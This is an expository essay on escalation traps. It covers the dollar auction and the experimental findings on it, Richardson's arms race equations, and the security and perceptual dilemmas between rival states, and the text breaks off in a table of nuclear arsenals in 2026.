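A herder who gives up his extra cow while his neighbours keep theirs loses 8. This is his *exit cost*, what an actor loses if it alone abandons its present course instead of continuing. If all ten herders gave up their extra cows together, each would gain. The herder's exit cost stays the same from year to year, but in other traps people find it harder to leave the longer they have stayed. The economist Martin Shubik devised a party game in which this seems to happen within minutes.

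### A dollar that two people pay for

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) describes an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids, but only the highest bidder gets the dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's advice to play it with a large crowd at a party. He wrote that once two people had bid, "the paradox of escalation is real".

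Suppose bids rise in steps of 5 cents and Ann and Ben are the last two bidders. Early on, both hope for a bargain. If Ann has bid 5 cents and Ben 10, she can quit and lose 5 cents, or bid 15 cents and perhaps make a profit of 85 cents.

When Ann has bid 50 cents and Ben 45, the auctioneer would collect 95 cents if the bidding stopped, and so lose 5 cents on the dollar. Ben then raises to 55 cents. The top two bids now add up to $1.05, so the auctioneer would make a profit. Platt called this the first of two "moments of truth". Ann and Ben can no longer both come out ahead, because together they would pay more than a dollar. Platt suggested that earlier, soon after the bidding passes 25 cents, one player could tell the other to take the dollar and split the profit. With bids of 30 and 25 cents, they would pay 55 cents and have 45 to divide.

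The second moment comes when Ann has bid $1 and Ben 95 cents. If Ben quits, he loses 95 cents. If he raises to $1.05 and wins, he loses only 5 cents, so he raises. From then on, only the auctioneer can make money. Ann was about to break even, but now she will lose a dollar if she quits and 10 cents if she bids $1.10 and wins.

The table follows Ben, who is always 5 cents behind when his turn comes.

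| Ben's last bid | Ann's bid | Ben quits | Ben raises by 10 cents and wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.10 | −$0.05 | +$0.85 | $0.90 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 | $0.90 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 | $0.90 |
| $1.95 | $2.00 | −$1.95 | −$1.05 | $0.90 |

Ben's loss from quitting grows with every round, but winning always leaves him 90 cents better off than quitting. He owes his last bid whether he quits or raises. One more raise costs him another 10 cents and may win him a dollar, so raising is as worthwhile at $1.95 as it was at 5 cents if Ann is equally likely to give up.

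Costanza stated this as a rule. Let *p* be the probability that Ann stops after Ben's next bid, so that he wins, and suppose that he will stop if she doesn't. Raising from 95 cents to $1.05 brings him *p* − 1.05 dollars on average, while quitting brings −0.95, so he does better to raise whenever *p* is above 0.1. Smaller steps lower the probability he needs, and Costanza noted that bidders often switch to them when they become unsure of winning. The tax on bids that he proposed would raise the probability needed. Ben can do the arithmetic correctly and still be ruined, because Ann is applying the same rule.

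### Three reasons for staying in

People who explain why somebody stayed too long in a losing course often run together three different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

One is the real cost of quitting, which includes only what quitting changes from now on. For Ben, it is the lost chance of winning a dollar, minus the price of another bid. The fisherman with a loan on his boat owes the bank the same amount whether he fishes or not, so the loan isn't part of his cost of quitting. If he could sell the boat for 20 but would earn 50 more at sea than ashore, quitting would cost him 30, whether he had paid 40 for the boat or 400.

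Such costs do rise in some traps. Platt compared the auction to drug addiction, with the first injection as an easy opening bid, but he left out withdrawal, which generally gets worse as the body adapts to larger doses. Someone addicted for five years therefore finds it harder to quit than someone addicted for five weeks, even if neither considers the past. Ben, by contrast, has no stronger reason to make the next bid as his debt grows.

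The sunk-cost error is treating money that is gone either way as a reason to spend more. The best-known name for the feeling behind it comes from the title of Teger's *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980). Hafenbrädl and Woike's *Competitive Escalation and Interventions* describes earlier bids in the dollar auction as sunk costs that a bidder should disregard. That is right, but it doesn't settle whether Ben should stop. He still has to decide whether to pay 10 cents for a chance at a dollar. He commits the error only if the 95 cents he has already bid leads him to accept odds he would have refused when he had bid 5 cents.

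In many projects, this error is hard to tell from a simple wish to finish, because the people who have spent the most are usually also closest to the end. The error is easier to see in the auction because the auction has no fixed end.

The remaining reason is loss of face. If Ben's friends will laugh at him for backing down, he may sensibly want to avoid that, since it hasn't happened yet. But how embarrassed he would be depends on who is watching and whether he can give a respectable excuse, neither of which affects the value of the dollar. In an organisation, one person may face the embarrassment while others pay to avoid it. For example, a chief executive who fears looking foolish can continue a failing project with the shareholders' money.

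Giving the decision to somebody new can help separate the reasons. Suppose Ben must still pay his 95 cents, but Carol takes over his bidding. She has the same chance of winning the dollar for another 10 cents, but she has spent nothing and has no pride at stake. If she raises, the prospects alone were enough to justify it. If she stops where Ben would have raised, his past spending or his pride probably influenced him, unless the two judge Ann differently. A new government or chief executive is in roughly Carol's position, at least until observers start to treat the policy as the newcomer's own.

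### How people bid

When Platt described the game, he knew of only one test. Layman Allen had auctioned a dollar for play money among people in his academic games groups, and in one run the bidding reached $4 before they tired of it. Because the bidders used play money, the test cannot show how people would bid with their own money.

Teger then studied the game at length in laboratories and classrooms. In the passages that Costanza quotes, people started bidding for many different reasons, but as the price neared a dollar, their motives narrowed to proving themselves the best, avoiding the stigma of quitting, punishing the other bidder, or recovering what they had spent. Only the last resembles a sunk-cost motive. Each bidder also felt that the other was forcing him to continue and must be crazy, without noticing that his opponent was under the same pressure.

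Experience did not protect people. Undergraduates, graduate students and faculty bid in much the same way, and department chairmen and experts on game theory were among those who went over a dollar. Classes of trainee army officers differed mainly in how the audience behaved. The onlookers cheered the bidders past a dollar and suggested further bids when they hesitated, so a bidder would have lost face by stopping. These classes asked for more auctions and went past the dollar two or three times in a row.

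J. Keith Murnighan, who taught negotiation, auctioned a $20 bill to an executive MBA class of about 70 students, and the bidding reached $2,000. The class's first auction had ended at $54. But he had raised the bid increment from $1 to $50 along the way, and the bidders did not have to pay the full amount. They may have guessed that they wouldn't have to, although they later said they had taken the auction seriously.

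Hafenbrädl and Woike removed most of these complications. Swiss students in groups of four, anonymous and out of sight of one another, bid by computer for 10 francs. They could raise by as little as a quarter of a franc, and they first had to pass a test on the rules. The highest bid still went above 10 francs in six of the seven groups, and the winners lost 4.64 francs on average. Seven groups of experienced managers bid under the same rules, and the highest bid went above 10 francs in four of them.

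These results weaken the case that saving face is the main cause, because the students had no audience and nobody could identify them afterwards. They might still have disliked losing to a stranger. To test how much that mattered, the experiment also had seven groups first bid for 10 francs in an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. Those bids were significantly lower, although two people still overpaid, by half a franc and a quarter of a franc. A wish to win therefore seldom makes people overpay unless losing also costs them money. However, the comparison cannot separate the real cost of quitting from the sunk-cost error, because making the loser pay creates both.

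Setting limits in advance did not help in the 10-franc auction. In 1979, however, the psychologists Joel Brockner and Jeffrey Rubin, who studied what they called *entrapment*, had found with a colleague that such limits could reduce over-investment. When 28 students set themselves limits before the auction, 24 of them chose 10 francs or less, but 11 of the 28 later bid more than they had planned. One auction reached 111 francs. Hafenbrädl and Woike think people cannot imagine, while calm, how much they will want to win once bidding starts. One participant wrote that "the rise of excitement made me lose my sense of the game".

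People learned from their own losses and from other people's. When the first groups of students played again, only one of the seven groups bid more than 10 francs. The same was true of groups whose members had first seen a table of the top three bidders' results in seven earlier auctions, where only one of those bidders had made a profit. As many of these players as before made at least one bid, but they stopped sooner. These results support Platt's advice to tell everybody about the game, provided that people are also told what happened to those who played.

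The laboratory figures are rough because each condition had only seven auctions. The largest test, held online, had about a thousand participants, and those in the auction bid for 50 cents against a computer that kept bidding until $1.10. People who played without preparation stopped at 42 cents on average, less than the prize was worth, though the average in a smaller online test was 65 cents. So Costanza's remark that the game "almost invariably" sells a dollar for well over a dollar is too strong. But 95 per cent of the unprepared players in the large test lost money, 36.5 cents on average, and they would have lost nothing if they had not bid.

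### An opening bid that ends the auction

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how two perfectly rational players would bid if each had a fixed amount of money, could not make deals or threats, and passed if bidding would leave them no better off. O'Neill found that the first player should make one carefully chosen bid and the other should pass.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each have $2.50, and that both know it. The solution comes from reasoning backwards.

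1. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the other player cannot top it. A player will jump to $2.50 only if this costs less than a dollar more than he has already bid. He must therefore have bid at least $1.55.
2. If Ann reaches $1.55 while Ben is at $1.50 or less, Ben knows that she will answer any ordinary raise by jumping to $2.50. He could win only by going to $2.50 himself, which would cost him at least another dollar. He quits, so $1.55 is as good as $2.50.
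3. A player who has already bid 60 cents will pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55 and win. A player who has bid less than 60 cents will not.
4. Ann therefore opens with 60 cents. If Ben answers with 65 cents, she will jump to $1.55. To beat her, he would have to bid $1.55 at once, which is too much for a dollar, so he passes.

Ann makes 40 cents, Ben loses nothing, and the auctioneer loses 40 cents.

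Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, give the general formula. If *b* is each player's budget and *s* the prize, both counted in the smallest steps allowed, then the opening bid should be

((*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1)) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. With 5-cent steps, a budget of $2.50 is 50 steps and a dollar is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves a remainder of 11, and adding 1 gives 12 steps, or 60 cents, in agreement with the reasoning above. Subtracting 1 from the prize gives 19 steps, or 95 cents, which is the most a player will add to win a dollar. The values 60 cents, $1.55 and $2.50 are therefore 95 cents apart.

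The opening bid is sensitive to the budgets. The formula gives 95 cents if each player has $2.85, but 5 cents if each has $2.90. Suppose Ann overestimates both budgets by a nickel, believing they are $2.90 when they are $2.85, and opens with 5 cents. Ben can then bid 95 cents and win the dollar, because Ann would have to bid $1.90 to beat him.

### Why real escalation does not stop there

O'Neill's result shows that rational players need not escalate once they have entered the auction, but it holds only under conditions that governments and companies seldom meet.

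Bidders rarely know exactly how much a rival can spend, and a rival may borrow more. O'Neill reasons backward from a final bid, but without any limit there is no final bid. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) shows that in the unlimited game, both players always stopping cannot be an equilibrium. If Ann knew that Ben would never bid, she could take the dollar for 5 cents. The paper lists O'Neill among writers who had claimed it was an equilibrium, although in his solution one player does bid. *Bubbles are rational* (2013) adds that rational players can escalate only in an infinite game.

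According to Waniek and colleagues, Wolfgang Leininger showed in 1989 that escalation can be part of an equilibrium when players choose at random. For example, suppose that in the unlimited auction with 5-cent steps, whoever is behind quits with probability 0.1 at each turn. Another raise then costs 10 cents and gives a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar immediately, so it breaks even on average, and neither player can do better by raising more or less often. After an opening bid of 5 cents, the bidding passes a dollar if the players make 20 more raises, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The auctioneer collects 95 cents on average.

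Rational escalation has a limit. Shubik had conjectured that the auctioneer could expect to make a profit, but Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that no equilibrium of the original game brings in more, on average, than the prize is worth. The basic reason is that anyone can avoid a loss by staying out, so rational bidders as a group will not expect to lose. The Swiss students and managers, however, lost heavily on average. Random quitting could explain why some of their auctions ran far past the prize, but not why the average one did. Those players must have misjudged their opponents, got carried away, or wanted something other than money.

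A bidder may also value the other player's loss. Waniek and colleagues studied a malicious bidder, who cares about nothing else. Suppose Ann follows O'Neill's strategy with a budget of $2.50 and doesn't know that Ben is malicious. She opens with 60 cents, and he bids 65. She jumps to $1.55, expecting him to give up, and he bids $2.50. Ann has lost $1.55. Ben has lost $1.50 after collecting the dollar, but he counts this as a success.

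Ann might play differently if she knew how spiteful Ben was. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues analysed bidders who know how spiteful the other is. If each values the rival's loss at least as much as his own gain, both spend most of their budgets. With budgets of $2.50 each, their final bids are $2.50 and $1.50, so the auctioneer receives $4 for a dollar. Two mildly spiteful players usually stop after a single bid. Teger's bidders, who wanted to punish each other as the price neared a dollar, may have become more spiteful as they played. A model that fixes each player's spite at the start does not include that change.

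Gabrielle Demange proved in 1992 that when players are unsure how strong their rivals are, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. In a dollar auction, both bidders know what the prize is worth, but Costanza pointed out that in an international conflict, both the value of winning and the full losses from the next move are unclear.

O'Neill's ban on deals is different, because relaxing it usually makes escalation less likely. Two bidders who can make a binding agreement before the auction need only one bid of 5 cents and can share the remaining 95. In practice, bidders often don't make such a deal because they don't trust each other or, in a large crowd, because a third person might bid.

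### The hand, the fist and the chain

The auction has only two bidders and one prize, but Platt described three wider patterns of *lock-in*, or behaviour whose consequences keep it going. He stressed that lock-in is not bad in itself. A society needs thousands of these patterns to supply food and goods, just as a body needs repeating enzyme cycles.

Platt took the *invisible hand* from Adam Smith. In a market with many competitors, it keeps prices and wages near a middle value without anyone directing them, and he thought majority elections pull political parties towards the centre in a similar way. Bidding in an ordinary auction for a dollar is also self-limiting. Each raise leaves the bidder with a smaller possible profit, until at a dollar there is nothing left to gain, and the loser walks away owing nothing. Shubik's auction removes this limit with a single rule change. The loser also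 has to pay, so the possible gain from another raise never shrinks.

Platt used the term *invisible fist* for competition that drives people away from a middle value instead of towards it, ending in escalation or the elimination of one of the alternatives. His examples included unrestrained pollution, the loss of good railway service, arms races (which Anatol Rapoport had compared to the dollar auction) and Gresham's law, the tendency of bad money to drive out good. Each passenger who leaves the railway gives the next one a stronger reason to go, whereas Ben's reason for bidding is no stronger at $1.95 than it was at 5 cents. The process can also become irreversible. Ben can quit at any time for a price he knows, but a driver cannot go back to the train after the line has closed.

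An *invisible chain* is a loop of interactions between two or more people in which each person's response keeps the others responding in the same way. Platt mentioned married couples who have the same argument over and over about money or the temperature of the room. He also cited an example from the psychiatrist Eric Berne's *Games People Play* (1964), in which an alcoholic is caught in a game with his long-suffering wife, his best friend and the barman.

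A chain doesn't have to escalate. A couple can repeat the same quarrel with the same intensity for twenty years, with no prize and no winner. A chain is also harder for one person to end than an auction. Ben can end the auction by not bidding, even if Ann wants it to continue. But a man who stops drinking still goes home to a wife who expects him to be drunk, and his friend still asks him to the bar.

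## Arms races between states

Two states can also form an invisible chain, in which each builds weapons because the other does and treats the other's new weapons as proof that it was right to build its own. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes arms races as enduring rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead them to compete in acquiring military strength.

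An arms race in this sense is a trap only if both states would be better off had neither armed, and if neither can safely stop alone. It may not be a trap if one state intends to invade the other. The threatened state may have no better choice than to arm, and the would-be invader may have no interest in a bargain that keeps both weak.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a British physicist and Quaker who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Lord Grey, who had been foreign secretary when Britain entered that war, later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war. Richardson cited Grey, and his model gives that idea a mathematical form:

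d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the levels of arms of countries A and B, and d*x*/d*t* and d*y*/d*t* are the rates at which those levels change. Three things affect each rate:

- *k* and *l*, the defence coefficients, measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms;
- *α* and *β* measure fatigue, the drag that the expense of a country's own arms places on further growth;
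- *g* and *h* are grievances, which push a country to arm whatever its rival has. They are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

If fatigue outweighs reaction (*αβ* > *kl*), the two countries settle at a fixed level of arms. If reaction outweighs fatigue (*αβ* < *kl*) and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

Suppose A starts with 20 units of arms and B with 10, and grievance adds 2 units a year to each. In the stable case, each country also adds 0.2 units a year for every unit its rival has, and fatigue removes 0.4 for every unit of its own. In the first year, A's arms therefore change by 0.2 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 + 2 = −4, and B's by 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 + 2 = +2. The runaway case swaps the two coefficients, so each country adds 0.4 for every unit its rival has and loses 0.2 for every unit of its own.

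| Year | Stable: A | Stable: B | Runaway: A | Runaway: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 12.4 | 26.8 | 25.2 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 42.0 | 41.7 |

In the stable case, both countries approach 10 units. In the runaway case, the weaker country nearly catches up, and both keep growing.

A race does not require a grievance on either side. If *g* and *h* are both −2 in the runaway case, the two countries stay at 10 units each only if they are exactly there. At 11 units each, fear outweighs contentment and fatigue together and they begin to race, while at 9 they disarm. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes on the model, quotes Richardson's view that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is only defensiveness.

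Richardson's equations do not model anyone making choices. He described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think", which makes them closer to Platt's account of reinforcement than to a game in which players compare outcomes.

### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on the defence budgets of four European powers before the First World War. His equations allow *x* and *y* to be negative, but a country cannot have fewer than zero weapons. In *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, a short note in *Nature*, he therefore redefined *x* as "threats minus co-operation". For the test, he measured threats by defence spending and cooperation by trade, so *x* is negative when trade exceeds defence spending.

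The table groups the budgets by alliance, in millions of pounds.

| | 1909 | 1910 | 1911 | 1912 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Russia | 115.3 | 119.4 | 127.8 | 145.0 | 166.7 |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 83.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 122.3 |
| Total | 199.2 | 204.8 | 214.9 | 238.7 | 289.0 |
| Gap | 31.4 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 44.4 |

Richardson assumed that both alliances had the same coefficients and that trade between them was constant. He could then add the two equations to predict that the yearly increase in total spending, plotted against the total, would lie on a straight line. The points did so almost exactly, and he called it a "marvelously good fit". The line has a slope of 0.73 a year and reaches zero growth at about £195 million. He thought goodwill between the alliances could have offset that much defence spending, but in 1909 they spent £199 million, and the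 race began.

However, five years of budgets yield only four points, and a total cannot show who was reacting to whom. The total would have followed the same straight line if each alliance had ignored the other and increased its spending each year by 0.73 of the amount by which that spending exceeded some baseline of its own.

The gap between the alliances is a better test of the simplified equations. If both sides have the same coefficients, the gap can widen only at a slowing pace, because the bigger spender feels more fatigue and faces a smaller threat. Instead, it widened by 2.6, then 6.7, then 10.6, before shrinking by 6.9 in the last year. The model therefore describes the alliances' combined spending far better than the spending of each. Different coefficients for each side might improve the fit, but five years of data are too few to estimate them reliably.

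Smith calls the wider difficulty an identification problem, meaning that different causes can produce the same figures. Spending may grow exponentially because of domestic pressures, such as a military-industrial complex, or because both countries are responding to a third. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas rejected the action-reaction account altogether, arguing that internal demands mostly drive national armaments policies. But some governments have openly based their plans on what rivals had. Before the First World War, for example, Britain aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two biggest navies combined.

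Later researchers had to make many choices that Richardson had left open, such as whether to measure arms by spending, share of national income or number of warheads, and how many years a country takes to react. If an estimate fails to support the theory, the theory may be wrong or the researcher may have chosen the wrong measure. A researcher who wants to confirm the theory can also keep changing these choices until the theory fits the data.

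Smith reports that most surveys of this work found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan had seemed an exception. Their military spending from 1962 to 1997 showed more sign of a steady action-reaction process, but the pattern appeared to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The earlier pattern is also disputed. When Ido Oren's 1994 analysis accounted for how hostile the two countries were to each other, the apparent race disappeared.

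Even if the equations fit an arms race perfectly, that would not show that the race was a trap, because the equations don't include what either side wanted. Two countries could match each other's weapons because both hoped to win a war.

### The superpower race as a trap

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport compared the US–Soviet arms race with the prisoner's dilemma and the dollar auction. Platt, who reported these comparisons, drew on thousands of games that student volunteers played for real money at his institute in Michigan. Pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly tended to settle into either steady cooperation or steady conflict, and the first few rounds seemed to determine which. A player whose partner kept defecting found it almost impossible to keep cooperating. Rapoport likened these patterns to the locked-in cooperation between the United States and Canada and the 25 years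 of locked-in hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union.

In his 1971 book *The Big Two*, Rapoport likened the arms establishments of the two superpowers to two con men jointly auctioning a dollar to their governments, with each new bid $10 billion instead of a nickel. In this comparison, the governments do the bidding, while the arms establishments urge them on and have their own interest in the race.

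Costanza developed the auction comparison in 1984. He described the prize as global political and economic domination and military security, and thought the superpowers had already bid more than it was worth. Like Teger's bidders, the two governments changed their aims, from buying security to reducing their insecurity without losing face. Each also thought the other was forcing it to continue. Costanza observed that US defence spending had changed little from one party's administration to the next, although the rhetoric had changed dramatically. This suggests that the situation mattered more than the personalities, as Teger had found in the auction.

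Costanza cited Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's *The War Trap* (1981) to show that states are vulnerable to such traps. The book covered interstate threats, interventions and wars over 162 years, and found that leaders started serious disputes only when they expected to gain, though they did not always act on that expectation. They sometimes miscalculated. In 1856, Prussia underestimated how much France and Britain would support Switzerland in a dispute over Neuchâtel, and backed down when it realized its mistake. These findings support the idea that governments pursue their own interests with imperfect information. They do not show that the arms race was a trap, because they concern decisions to start disputes, and Prussia escaped its mistake fairly easily.

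The auction also differs from an arms race in what the lower bidder gets. Ben's 95 cents buy him nothing if Ann wins the dollar, but a country with fewer missiles than its rival can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive for it to retaliate. It therefore has less need to outbuild its rival, and at some point it can stop building without losing the value of the missiles it has.

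### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* exists when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. John Herz named the problem in 1950. In a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race.

Suppose state A fears an invasion and buys tanks to defend its border. State B sees the tanks but cannot be sure that A will keep them at home, because no government above the two states can guarantee it. So B buys tanks too. A assumes B knows that A's purchase was defensive, so it takes B's purchase as a sign of hostility and buys more. Both states have now spent heavily without becoming any safer.

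Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If one unit of arms can hold off three attacking units, each country needs only a third of what its rival has, so both can feel safe with equal forces. If a defender needs three units to hold off one, each country wants three times as much as its rival, and they cannot both have that. In Richardson's terms, a strong defence keeps *k* and *l* low.

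It also matters whether observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds them reveals much more about its intentions than one that builds tanks. Even a weapon that can only intercept other weapons may alarm a rival. A missile shield would weaken the rival's threat to retaliate and so make it less dangerous to attack first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) cites an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the missile defence that the Trump administration plans to build.

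Misunderstanding can make the danger worse. Jervis (1988) noted that leaders may think a policy is safe when it is very dangerous. Late in a serious conflict, they may also believe that war is inevitable and that only striking first can limit the destruction. But a state can face a security dilemma without misjudging anything. If state A doesn't know whether state B is hostile, arming may be a sensible precaution even if B turns out to be peaceful.

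### Which game the superpowers were playing

Researchers traditionally modelled the US–Soviet arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On this reading, each government would have kept building weapons even if it had been sure the other would stop.

In Jervis's account, an arms race can instead be a trust dilemma. A state that wants only to be safe has no reason to exploit a rival's restraint and would rather save the money. It arms because it is not confident enough that its rival will hold back. With the trust-dilemma payoffs used earlier, it will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

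The psychologist Scott Plous proposed a third possibility. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defined a *perceptual dilemma* by three conditions:

1. both sides prefer mutual reductions to every other outcome;
2. both want above all to avoid disarming while the other arms;
3. each believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

Both sides have the preferences of a trust dilemma, but each thinks the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the other to arm regardless of what it does itself, so both arm, and each sees the other's arming as confirmation of its fears.

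Small doubts can combine to produce the same result. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B prefers mutual reductions, and an 80 per cent chance that a B with that preference will show restraint rather than arm out of fear of A. The overall chance that B shows restraint is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, which is just too low for A to disarm.

The table also includes *deadlock*, in which both sides prefer an arms race to mutual restraint.

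| Game | What a state would do if sure that its rival would hold back | Why both keep arming |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Arm | Arming pays whatever the rival does |
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | Neither is confident enough in the other |
| Perceptual dilemma | Hold back | Each thinks the other wants to be the only one armed |
| Deadlock | Arm | Both prefer the race to mutual restraint |

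Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared these preferences using a survey of the United States Senate. He could not survey the Soviet leadership, so he used surrogates for the Soviet political elite and reviewed statements by American and Soviet politicians. In the 1993 article, he added surveys in which members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated the preferences of US and Soviet leaders. He concluded that a perceptual dilemma described the race better than a prisoner's dilemma, though he accepted that the superpowers' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

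The surveys are better evidence about beliefs than about preferences. A senator has good reason to say that he wants both sides to disarm, whether or not he would give up an American advantage. Foreign legislators have less reason to flatter either superpower, but they can only guess what its leaders want. The Soviet surrogates had no power over Soviet weapons. If each superpower's politicians wrongly thought the other side wanted superiority, that would support Plous's explanation, but showing that they were wrong requires evidence of what the other side's leaders wanted.

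Plous (1987), in a second article titled *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, reports an experiment on how people in a perceptual dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma respond to concessions. Participants faced a strategy that either maintained the status quo or took disarmament initiatives. The status quo strategy kept them competing in both dilemmas. The initiatives drew significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. In 1993 Plous accordingly suggested a clear series of such initiatives with a time limit. The limit lets a state that is wrong about its rival stop before it has given up too much. The experiment shows that unilateral restraint could work if the superpowers were in a perceptual dilemma, but it does not show that they were.

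### When restraint can last

"Arms Races and Cooperation" (1985), by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson, examines when cooperation arises in arms races, without assuming that every race is a prisoner's dilemma. The prospects for cooperation depend on what each side prefers, on whether the states act alone, bargain tacitly or negotiate, and on how accurately each can observe the other's actions. Reassurance can be enough in a trust dilemma but achieves nothing in deadlock, because neither side wants mutual restraint.

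Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. Take the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual arming, and 5 for arming alone. Suppose each country holds back until it discovers that the other has armed, and then arms permanently. Compared with continued restraint, a country that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round. If *d* is the probability that the rivalry continues for another round, restraint is at least as good as cheating when *d* is one half or more.

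Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the cheat gains 2 in each round before losing anything, and restraint is worthwhile only when *d* is at least about 0.71. Countries with a 60 per cent chance of another round could therefore restrain each other if they noticed cheating at once, but not if it remained secret for an extra round. False alarms are a different problem, because if A mistakes an old factory for a new missile plant and arms in response, B sees what looks like unprovoked cheating.

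### The case for arming

Many strategists deny that restraint was an option. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that an arms race is a mistake only if the state had a better option at the time. A state facing a greedy rival may need to build up its forces to deter an attack, and if the rival builds more in response, that does not show that restraint would have been safer.

This argument also applies to a state that is unsure whether its rival is greedy or frightened. Suppose racing carries a 10 per cent risk of war in either case, while holding back carries a 40 per cent risk if the rival is greedy and a 2 per cent risk if it is frightened. The state does better to race whenever it thinks there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, even if it thinks the rival is more likely to be frightened.

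But a race can be rational for each country and still be a trap. If both countries are in fact frightened and both make this calculation, each accepts a 10 per cent risk when 2 per cent was possible. Glaser's argument justifies their individual decisions, but the joint result is no better. The argument is an objection to the trap model only where at least one side prefers the race or would use the other's restraint to attack.

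Some writers think this describes America's rivals well. The foreword to Dodge (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that these rivals arm because they have hostile political goals. On this view, they use arms control to seek advantages over the United States, while Americans expect agreements to benefit both sides and have been repeatedly disappointed for a century. If rivals will break any agreement that limits them, unilateral trust is dangerous. But hostility alone does not establish deadlock. Two governments that detest each other may still prefer smaller arsenals if an extra thousand missiles on each side would leave the balance unchanged.

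Building more weapons may even make war less likely. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Suppose each missile in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average, and a country will not attack if at least 50 enemy missiles would survive. If each side has 60 missiles, a surprise attack leaves the victim with 30, too few to deter the attack. If each has 200, 100 survive and both sides are deterred. In this example, an arms race from 60 to 200 missiles each makes both countries safer, and cutting back to 60 would make them less safe again.

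*Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their model, found that its results depend on questionable assumptions about when states would attack and about the nature of nuclear war. In the example, the result reverses if better guidance lets each missile destroy an average of 0.9 enemy missiles instead of 0.5, because only 20 of the 200 then survive and striking first becomes tempting again. The same race can therefore stabilise a rivalry by adding missiles and destabilise it by making them more accurate. The calculation also leaves out accidents and false warnings, which may be more dangerous when there are more weapons.

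### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations do not include a decision to fight. He took unlimited growth in arms to mean war, but a critic, Professor Piaggio, said bankruptcy would be a more natural interpretation. Richardson also found that historians had mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he thought they might have overlooked some.

Michael Wallace's 1979 study seemed to show a much stronger connection. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 (82 per cent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent).

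Critics objected to how Wallace counted his cases. He divided large wars into pairs of opposing countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases, although the countries in them had hardly made separate decisions to fight. His measure could also identify a race when only one of the two countries was arming rapidly. Paul Diehl's 1983 reanalysis combined related disputes and looked for build-ups on both sides. Of 86 disputes, 12 followed a mutual build-up. Three of those 12 became wars (25 per cent), as did 10 of the other 74 (about 14 per cent). With only 12 races, one war more or less would change the 25 per cent figure by about 8 percentage points.

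Both studies started from disputes, so they cannot show how often an arms race leads to one. Later researchers broadly agree that races are dangerous under some conditions, and at least one set of findings suggests that nuclear weapons reduce the danger. They still disagree about whether races cause wars or result from hostility that would have led to war anyway. A correlation between races and wars cannot settle this, because states tend to arm against the countries they expect to fight. It also cannot show how much states waste on weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but if both would have been as safe with far fewer weapons, they wasted what they spent on the rest.

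### Nuclear arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. The military stockpile in the table includes warheads in storage as well as those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column adds retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Country | Stockpile, January 2025 | Stockpile, January 2026 | Deployed, January 2026 | All warheads, January 2026 |
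|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
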